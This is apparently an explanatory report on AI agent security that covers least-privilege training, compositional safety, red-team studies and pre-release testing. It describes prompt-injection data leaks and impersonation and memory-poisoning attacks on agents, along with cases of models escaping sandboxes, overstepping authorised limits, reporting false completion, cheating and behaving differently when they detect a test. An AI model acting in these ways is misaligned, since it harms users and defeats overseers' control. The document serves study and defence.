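|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| List of allowed tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools and argument values | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools, argument values and order | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Each further check stops fewer attacks and prevents more harmless tasks from being completed. At least 15 percent of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, the same problem as the backup agent's missing credential store. GPT-4o completed 67 percent of the harmless tasks without any checks. If every blocked call ends its task, that falls to 60 percent with the list alone and 49 percent with the full set of checks.

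Some of this blocking is avoidable. Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data, reasoning that an attack does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. With checks on tools and argument values, the exemption cut blocked tasks from 16.2 to 8.8 percent without letting more attacks through at the harmful step. Web page fetches still had to be checked because they can also leak data.

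AgentDojo's own tool filter did better on task completion. Before the run starts, a model picks the relevant tools and the filter hides the rest. In full runs with the same model, attacks succeeded 6.5 percent of the time and the agent completed 69.7 percent of harmless tasks, so the filter did not measurably reduce task completion. An agent that never sees a tool can look for another route, whereas the agents in Shavit's replayed runs could not adapt to a block. However, AgentDojo's agents have only 11 to 28 tools, and it may be harder to predict which tools an open-ended repair will need.

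The size of the benefit also depends on the model. When Shavit ran a pilot of 20 live attacks on the newer GPT-5.2, none succeeded, even without a defence. However, GrantBox's more carefully disguised instructions had succeeded against the earlier GPT-5 about 90 percent of the time in its step-by-step mode, so the pilot's result may be due as much to the attacks used as to the model.

Developers can also train a model to use less authority. Tu and Tu score every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running programs, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. A run's score on each is the highest that any of its actions reached. Every task has its own allowance, and the training penalises only what exceeds it:

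excess = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

If the agent's task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, its allowance for changing data is zero, so editing the file counts as excess. If the task is to copy a record into a database, the same kind of edit is within the allowance.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 such tasks. On 500 tasks kept out of training, the share of runs that completed the task with the required evidence and without excess authority rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. Most of that gain came from better task completion. Training also reduced the share of runs in which the model exceeded its authority from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, but eliminating all of those cases would have raised the success rate to about 69 percent at most.

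The result comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63 percent and the other two about 86 percent. The tasks were synthetic, and the restraint did not carry over well to a different test. On the scenarios Yang and colleagues built, the model used unnecessary power in 45.2 percent of cases before training and 45.0 percent after.

A further 400 training tasks, half of them in the style of those scenarios, lowered the rate to 38.05 percent, and an explicit instruction to prefer less powerful tools lowered it to 26.65 percent. Yang and colleagues used their own training to lower Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, which means the model still chose more powerful tools than it needed in over a quarter of scenarios. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not in place of them.

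### Specialists that work together

If the operations agent's work is split among fifteen specialists, each may still have much of the original agent's reach, because the specialists can pass information and requests to each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives a way to calculate how much. It links one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation to matter. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything it is permitted to do itself, plus everything that agents further along the chain of links are permitted to do.

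The distance between two permissions depends on the smallest part of the organisation that contains both. If that part is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2 to the power −(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive data. In the paper's invented example, one agent handles wire transfers in Finance and writes to an approval queue. Another agent reads that queue and works on software releases in Engineering. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top, so the distance is 1/8. A sensitivity factor of 1.75 raises it to about 0.22, just enough to reach the example's threshold. Neither agent holds both permissions, but an approval from the first can release access for the second.

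The company's specialists could recombine in the same way. For example, a mailbox agent might read a supplier's email and write a ticket, which a cloud agent reads before changing a server. A sentence planted in the email can then reach the cloud agent, even though that agent never opens email. Many designs also include a coordinating agent that assigns tasks and collects results. In the theory, every such connection runs both ways, since a returned result can contain instructions too. If all the links pass the threshold, each specialist in theory has the effective reach of the whole group.

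This is a worst case, and the paper supports it with a formal model rather than an experiment. A link makes influence possible, but the second agent may not obey. Even so, passing through a few agents may not weaken an attack much. If each of three agents in a row independently followed a planted instruction 85 percent of the time, roughly GrantBox's average, 61 percent of attacks would get through all three.

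The specialists do add hand-offs that the company can control. It could allow the mailbox agent to pass on only a ticket number and one of five fault codes, so that a planted sentence could not get through. It could also cut the link to the cloud agent and have a person carry the request. These restrictions take work to maintain, because the number of possible one-way links grows from 210 with fifteen agents to 1,560 with forty. They also bring back the problem of blocked work, since a fault that fits none of the five codes has to wait for someone to read the ticket.

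### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares one broad agent with a team of specialists on the same work. Yang and colleagues and GrantBox compare models, and Pan and colleagues describe current practice. AgentDojo comes closer by testing one agent with and without a filter that removes tools it doesn't need for the task. The filtered agent resisted attacks far better and completed no less work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, however, found that agents with a broad command line handled some kinds of office task more consistently than agents with ready-made tools. Both results could hold for the same agent, because the first concerns attacks and the second concerns ordinary reliability.

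A direct comparison of specialised and general-purpose agents would use the same model and the same mix of jobs for both, including some jobs that the specialists' designers had not foreseen. It would count unfinished jobs as well as unwanted changes. Testers would attack the hand-offs between specialists as well as the agents themselves. Reviewers would spend equal hours on each side and record how many bad actions they caught.

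## If every component passes its tests, is the whole agent safe?

Component tests can show that each part of an agent works correctly, but not that the parts are safe together, because some harms result from a combination of correctly working parts. Engineers can work out some of these combinations on paper, but they have to run the assembled agent to find others.

### What component tests do well

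Software engineers commonly run many small tests and a few large ones. Mike Cohn's book *Succeeding with Agile* (2009) popularised this arrangement as the test pyramid, with tests of single units at the bottom, tests of services in the middle and a few tests through the user interface at the top. For the operations agent, the bottom layer would test each tool without a model. The middle layer would give the model one situation at a time and check which tool call it returns. The top layer would test whole repairs from end to end.

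Tests in the bottom layer run quickly. If developers write 50 tests for each of the 60 tools and each test takes a hundredth of a second, all 3,000 finish in 30 seconds. The same number of end-to-end runs at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Developers can therefore repeat the small tests after every change and find out within a minute whether the change broke something.

Small tests also make faults easier to locate. If the refund agent's payment tool accepts a request for 150 dollars, the fault is in the payment tool. But if the operations agent fails to repair a backup, the cause could be the model, its instructions, a tool, or something that happened twenty steps earlier.

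Some component tests check limits that hold whatever the model does, such as the payment tool's 100-dollar cap. Tests of the model are less conclusive, because its output varies from run to run.

### A leak with no faulty tool

Suppose an employee asks the operations agent why last night's backup failed. The agent finds an unfamiliar error message in the log and looks it up on the web. One result is a forum page where an attacker has written that the fix is to email the server's settings file to a support address. The file contains passwords. The agent opens it, attaches it to an email and sends it.

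Every tool did what its tests required. The web reader returned the page accurately, the file reader opened a file the agent was allowed to read, and the email tool delivered the message to the address it was given. The requirement that passwords stay inside the company applies to the agent as a whole, and no single tool could check it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against a common combination in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found data leaks of this kind since 2023. The vendors fixed most of them quickly. They had no reliable way to stop the model from following planted text, so they usually broke up the combination by closing the route through which the data left.

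The model's component tests might include planted instructions, and the company might filter outgoing email. Both help, but a good test result is weaker evidence of safety against attacks than against ordinary faults. The rule of three holds only if future runs resemble the tests, and an attacker can keep rewording the forum page until something works. Willison distrusts filters whose makers claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because web security engineers would consider that a failing grade.

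Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should have a person's approval or another reliable check. The third item is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who tricks an agent into deleting a backup.

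Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developers can block the attack in any of three ways: let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep real private data away from it, or have it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The operations agent has all three properties during almost every repair. Meta suggests an agent can sometimes change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could not send the passwords out. This would suit an agent that only diagnoses faults, but one that also repairs them could still damage something on the attacker's instructions. Meta also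 says following the rule is not enough, because it doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and a user may approve an action without reading it.

### Calculating what a set of tools can reach

The leak is one of many possible dangerous combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes a general way to find such combinations. It represents each capability as a point and each rule as a link from one or more points to a new one. A rule applies only when all of its preconditions are present. For example, an agent planning a trip to Paris can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa check.

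The closure of a set of capabilities is every capability the agent can reach from it. To compute the closure, a program starts with that set, applies every rule whose preconditions are met, and adds the resulting capabilities. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new. The original set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

Three rules are enough to describe the leak:

1. Reading web pages leads to a planted instruction in the agent's context.
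2. A planted instruction and access to private files lead to private text collected for the attacker.
3. Collected private text and the ability to send email lead to a leak, which is forbidden.

If the process starts with all three tools, the first round adds the planted instruction, the second adds the collected text, and the third adds the leak. The process stops before adding the leak if any tool is missing.

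| Starting tools | What the rules add | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and email | Nothing | No |
| Web and email | Planted instruction | No |
| Files and web | Planted instruction, collected text | No |
| Files, web and email | Planted instruction, collected text, leak | Yes |

Spera's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but unsafe when combined. In the table's example, files and web are safe together and email is safe alone, but all three together are not. The smallest possible example has two capabilities, one forbidden outcome and one rule that requires both capabilities.

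The theorem depends on some rules having more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, any unsafe outcome the combined set could reach would also be reachable from a single capability in it. Whichever of the two original sets contained that capability would already have been unsafe. Testing each tool separately would then be enough, provided each test traced all of the tool's consequences. It isn't enough when rules have joint preconditions, and in the leak example even testing every pair of tools would miss the problem.

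Spera found joint preconditions in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded or specified tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks. The share was 47.4 percent in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies and people checked a tenth of them, and 36.5 percent in TaskBench, which comes with its own dependency labels. Tests on two more benchmarks were still pending.

Joint preconditions are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous. Most are probably harmless, like needing a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera counted dependencies and says the result does not show that any safety incident occurred.

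The method also depends on a complete list of rules. The leak example omits the rule that an agent can send data out in the address of a web page it requests. With that rule added, file and web access together are unsafe even without email, though the pair would have been classed as safe under the original list. Computing a closure is fast even for a long list of rules, so most of the work is writing the list.

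The closure contains what an agent could do, but not how likely the agent is to do it. An agent that follows a planted instruction once in a million runs has the same closure as one that follows it every time, so the method is more useful for deciding which combinations to test or separate than for estimating risk. Spera works for an AI company, Minerva CQ, and reports a provisional patent on the method, so there is a commercial interest in its adoption.

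### When proofs about parts combine

Computer scientists knew well before AI agents that connecting secure systems can make them insecure. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough studied systems that handle both secret and public information. He showed that two systems could each meet a standard definition of the time for hiding secret activity from outsiders, but reveal that activity once connected.

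Two programs that are each safe alone can leak a secret when they are connected. Suppose one publishes a secret number after adding a random number to it, and the other publishes only a random number. Neither output reveals the secret on its own. But if an engineer connects the programs so that both use the same random number, anyone can subtract one output from the other and recover the secret.

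McCullough also proposed a stricter security property that still holds when systems are connected. So only some properties are lost when systems are connected, and engineers can sometimes choose ones that hold. Spera acknowledges this older work and claims to have formalized the problem in a new way for AI agents, not to have discovered it.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which goes back to work by Cliff Jones and others around the early 1980s, sets out when proofs about components can be combined into a proof about the whole system. Engineers specify what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. In the refund agent, the payment tool might assume that the customer number it receives belongs to a verified customer, and guarantee to pay that customer at most 100 dollars. The harness might guarantee that it passes on only the number returned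 by the identity check. If the identity check is correct, the two proofs together show that the agent can pay only verified customers, and at most 100 dollars at a time.

Component tests can show that the whole agent is safe only if other components guarantee every assumption each component depends on, for every input that can occur. The descriptions of the components must also include every way they affect each other, such as through a shared folder or a saved password. If two components depend on each other to work correctly, the engineers have to prove that neither can go wrong first.

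The email tool in the password leak was built on the assumption that whoever calls it wants the message sent. Its developers may never have written this down, because in older programs a person pressed the send button. In the operations agent, only the model could guarantee it. Every tool can pass its tests even when nothing guarantees that the assumption holds.

Nobody can currently guarantee that a language model will ignore planted text because, as Willison points out, models cannot reliably judge the importance of instructions by where they came from. Tests can show that a model usually ignores such text, but an assume-guarantee proof needs it to ignore every text an attacker might write. A weaker, statistical guarantee would have to assume that attackers write the kind of text the testers tried, which nobody can promise.

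Engineers can still prove some properties of an agent without assuming anything about the model. If the email tool delivers only to company addresses, the agent cannot email passwords to an outsider, whatever the model writes. A component test of the email tool is then evidence about the whole agent. This guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as that no company address forwards its mail outside, but engineers can meet them with ordinary code and settings and check that they hold.

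This approach can establish that the agent never pays more than a set limit or never writes to a certain database, but not that it diagnosed the fault correctly or chose the right file to edit, because those results depend on the model's choices. Strict limits also block some useful work, as they did for the backup agent without a credential store.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

Experiments on assembled agents have found failures that separate tests of the model and tools could easily miss. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them and trying to break them.

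The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and lasting memory. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, unrestricted use of the command line, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could also message it.

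The researchers put an invented owner's personal details in a mailbox managed by one agent, Jarvis. Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number from an email, but when the stranger asked for the emails themselves, it handed over the number along with bank and medical details. The model would have passed a component test that asked it directly for the number.

Another agent, Ash, passed one identity check and failed a very similar one. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and asked for privileged actions. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to a record of the earlier conversation, so it accepted the name, followed instructions to delete its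 memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

A missing tool contributed to a third failure. A researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so once the researcher approved. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall Ash's email software.

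In Spera's model, removing a capability from a safe set never makes it unsafe. Ash's case is consistent with this, because the command line had made the reset possible all along. But the closure doesn't show which route an agent will take, and without the more limited tool, Ash took a destructive one. Testing only the email tools would not have revealed this, because the damage came through the command line.

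A slower attack used Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded the agent to help write a set of rules for its Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory file. The rules were on an outside website where the researcher could still edit them, and the researcher later added harmful instructions disguised as holidays with special customs. Ash refused about half the time at first, but eventually complied in every case as the researcher kept rewording the instructions. Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down and sent one of them the link to the rules without being asked. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server.

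Other failures used up resources. More than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled one mail server. Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other's messages kept doing so for about an hour. In another test, when asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no end condition, then reported that the setup was complete.

Many attacks failed. An agent decoded a hidden instruction to spread false warnings and refused to post it. It also rejected instructions in an image, fake system settings and more than 14 variations on false authority tags. Ash refused to forge an email's sender address. Jarvis, which had already given away the contents of its mailbox, refused to alter the stored emails directly, even though a researcher pointed out that it technically could.

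A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging that same account. If the account had really been stolen, the thief could have given the same answer. A test that scored only the final decision would have passed both agents.

The failed attacks were mostly recognisable tricks, which developers can collect in a test suite for a model. The successful ones more often depended on the situation: a new channel, a missing tool, or a document that changed after the agent had saved the link. This suggests that component tests cover the recognisable tricks better, but Shapira and colleagues did not set out to compare the two kinds of attack. They also warn that a failed attempt proves little. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner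 before one succeeded.

The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which says that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message them directly. In assume-guarantee terms, they violated an assumption the software relied on. Companies can make the same mistake when they add a personal assistant to a shared chat channel, but the results are less informative about agents that only their owners can reach.

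### Tracing weak components through real workflows

Searching an agent's code for weak components has the opposite problem from component testing, because it can produce long lists of suspected faults, many of which an attacker could never reach. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to connect suspected weaknesses into a complete attack and then runs it on the assembled agent.

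AgentLens first reads the agent's code and maps its components and how data and control pass between them. It marks suspected weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability databases and its own scan of the code, and adds the defences it finds. Then it searches for paths from something an outsider can influence, such as a file in a code project, to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For every path it keeps, a language model writes a test attack and embeds it in a realistic task of up to five turns.

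The agent performs the task with its normal defences switched on. AgentLens checks whether a security violation occurs, and security experts review the findings. Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five popular open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Suspected weak points | Paths tested | Average weak points per path | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 2.53 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 1.00 | 6 |
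| Goose | 303 | 12 | 3.83 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 1.06 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 1.82 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | – | 44 |

The number of suspected weak points did not reliably predict the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Goose had nearly ten times as many weak points as Roo-Code but only two more vulnerabilities. The remaining weak points are not necessarily harmless, because AgentLens merges similar paths and one path can contain several weak points. The audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities are listed in the public CVE register of software flaws.

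A flaw in Aider shows how two components can each omit the same check. An attacker writes a project's introductory file so that it presents an internal cloud address as a source of documentation. A server can use such an address to retrieve information about itself that outsiders should not see. One Aider function picks out the address and asks the user to confirm the request, and another fetches the page. Neither checks whether the address is internal. When AgentLens asked Aider to test the connection as part of an ordinary programming task, Aider sent the request.

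A component test could have caught this if someone had written down that the fetching function must reject internal addresses. The end-to-end run showed that nobody had assigned that check to either function. Once developers know this, they can add a quick component test to stop the fault from returning.

The table also suggests that some failures of an assembled agent come from a single fault. Paths contained almost four weak points on average in Goose, but only one in MetaGPT and barely more than one in Cline. Better tests of single components might have found many of the vulnerabilities in MetaGPT and Cline, but AgentLens still had to run the whole agent to check whether an attacker could reach them.

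Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier tools on Aider and on Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Agent Audit, which examines code without running it, found three confirmed vulnerabilities in Aider and none in Langflow, where its false alarms included dummy passwords in test files. AgentFuzz, which sends single prompts, found none in Aider and three in Langflow. AgentLens found eight in Aider and eleven in Langflow. AgentLens's own developers made the comparison, but the results fit their explanation that some faults appear only after several turns of a task.

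Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in the five coding agents. To estimate its coverage, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Jarvis. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two of the 20 without AgentLens. The model may have seen descriptions of these flaws in its training, but its poor result without AgentLens suggests that this helped little.

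AgentLens needs the agent's source code, and its results mostly concern coding agents. Its checks look for security violations, so they would probably pass a run in which the operations agent deletes the wrong backup without instructions from an attacker.

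## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

An end-to-end test can reveal faults that component tests miss, but testers still arrange the conditions. How well the results predict the agent's behaviour in use depends on how closely those conditions match real use. Most published figures on this come from OpenAI, which has both the models and the records of how people use them.

### How tests differ from use

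| | In a typical test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Tasks the testers thought of, often chosen to be hard | Whatever people ask for |
| Run length | Minutes, or a fixed number of steps | Hours or days |
| Data | Invented records that stay still | Live records that others are changing |
| Other people | One simulated user | Colleagues, suppliers and attackers |
| Safeguards | Often off, to show what the model does by itself | On, if someone configured them properly |
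| Signs of a test | Often plain | Few |

Other people are hard to simulate because they adapt. For example, the researcher who took over the agent Ash failed at first, then succeeded by opening a new private channel.

These differences can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it will be in use. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network. The model took control in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The attack was easier because AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thought a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the model's results. The test doesn't show how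 these differences would balance out at a real company. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A good score may also overstate how well an agent does its job, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat.

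### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed in a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI began with limited, monitored internal use of the model.

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had it work on a public contest in training small language models and told it to post the results only to the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part. In other work, the model took steps that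 each looked acceptable but together produced an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that reviewed the whole trajectory as it developed, rather than each action separately. If the monitor detected signs that the model was getting around a limit, it could pause the session and alert the user, who decided whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

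Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

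OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It also says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no rates for either.

The evidence for the fix is weak. OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the cases and judged how severe the remaining problems were. The replays also do not reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI could only imperfectly rebuild the original environments. A replay may therefore go well because the safeguards worked or because the model happened to act differently. Even an exact replay would give little evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI already knew about these cases.

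### Tests built from real usage

A developer can also take test cases from ordinary use, without waiting for a failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
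3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have another model grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
5. Use the share of bad responses as a forecast, and run the same graders on real conversations after release to check it.

The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

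Among rates that changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

A simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, did about as well as the simulation overall. It had a smaller error for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation's average score was no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, so a developer could use it mainly to predict what a new model will change.

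The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so both omit any misbehaviour that the graders cannot recognise.

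Matching the environment is harder for an agent. Suppose the company replays last month's tickets with a new model in its operations agent. The new model may open a log that the old one never opened, so the records contain no result to give it. Running the new model's commands on the live system would risk the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool results. They gave it the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared the real and simulated trajectories to identify the real one. It was wrong 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with all of them, where guessing would give 50 percent. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex. A company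 with messier systems may find it harder to reach the same realism.

Simulations run before release can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Simulations based on old conversations may also never give a new model the chance to use a new ability.

Outside evaluators also rarely get access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues did not check whether public data would work for agents.

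### Whether a model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% |
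| Ordinary evaluations | 98.9–100% |

The clues in ordinary evaluations were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while doing a task. In tests for hidden scheming, 26.8 percent of GPT-5.2's runs contained reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, far below the near-perfect rate of recognising tests when asked directly. In real conversations, the figure was 0.018 percent.

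Simulations of agents look less like real use. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models, was 0.76 percent.

OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read chat messages. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's output mentioned that the task might be a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

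Even if Astra had behaved perfectly in every task it recognised as a test, leaving those tasks out would raise its serious flag rate only from 0.063 to 0.069 percent. But the tests could understate the rate by much more if Astra recognised mainly the tasks most likely to make it misbehave, or if it recognised some tests without mentioning it.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger obstacle in tests designed to provoke deception. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days of testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way.

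### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and AISI each built a test from past incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned targets. The two tests ranked the same two models in opposite order.

OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a weakly protected server from which they could steal the answers. Attacking that server was outside the task. Without production safeguards and at the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the server in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

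AISI's test also began with a difficult hacking exercise, in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. This time the temptation was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others install. Language models produced all the tool results, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity in the released product.

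Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

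| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planted server | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI's supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, serious flags | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A developer who had run only the first test would have expected Astra to do better on the second than it did. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. Whatever Astra learned from that helped with the planted server but did not reliably carry over to AISI's scenario.

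The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's post, reports 60 attacks in 499 runs of AISI's test. That is 12 percent, well below 29.2 percent, and the two figures may come from different versions of the test. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Companies can copy that precaution with very little effort, though 2 in 500 is still too many for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

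Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An attentive person would probably have refused permission. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to answer its requests, so this part of the test resembles some real use.

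The 29.2 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone. That rate would depend on three quantities:

rate in use = share of tasks like the test × attack rate on those tasks × share of attacks the safeguards miss

AISI's test addresses only the second. Suppose one task in 10,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss one attack in 100. About 3 attacks would then get past the safeguards in every 10 million tasks, or two a week for a service that handles a million tasks a day. If the safeguards missed one attack in ten, about 20 a week would get through. The share of tasks that resemble the test and the safeguards' miss rate are both invented here, and a customer would need real figures to judge the product.

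Even the second quantity is uncertain, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. It may have attacked because it believed nothing was real, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also have held back in some runs because it suspected a test. AISI points out, though, that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits.

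AISI summarises its result as a comparison with earlier OpenAI models in simulations, which is the claim the test best supports. The figure is also a reason to test the safeguards, since the model alone cannot be relied on to avoid such attacks.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. This exposes the model to real tasks, live data and unscripted users, which even the best simulation lacks. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model this way, and could pause access while few people were using it.

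The main benefit of releasing an agent to a small share of users first is that fewer failures happen before someone steps in. Suppose an agent fails badly once in 10,000 runs, a full release would mean 100,000 runs a day, and the developer needs a week to notice a failure and stop the agent. A full release would produce about 70 failures in that week, while a release to 1 percent of users would produce one or two, including the first.

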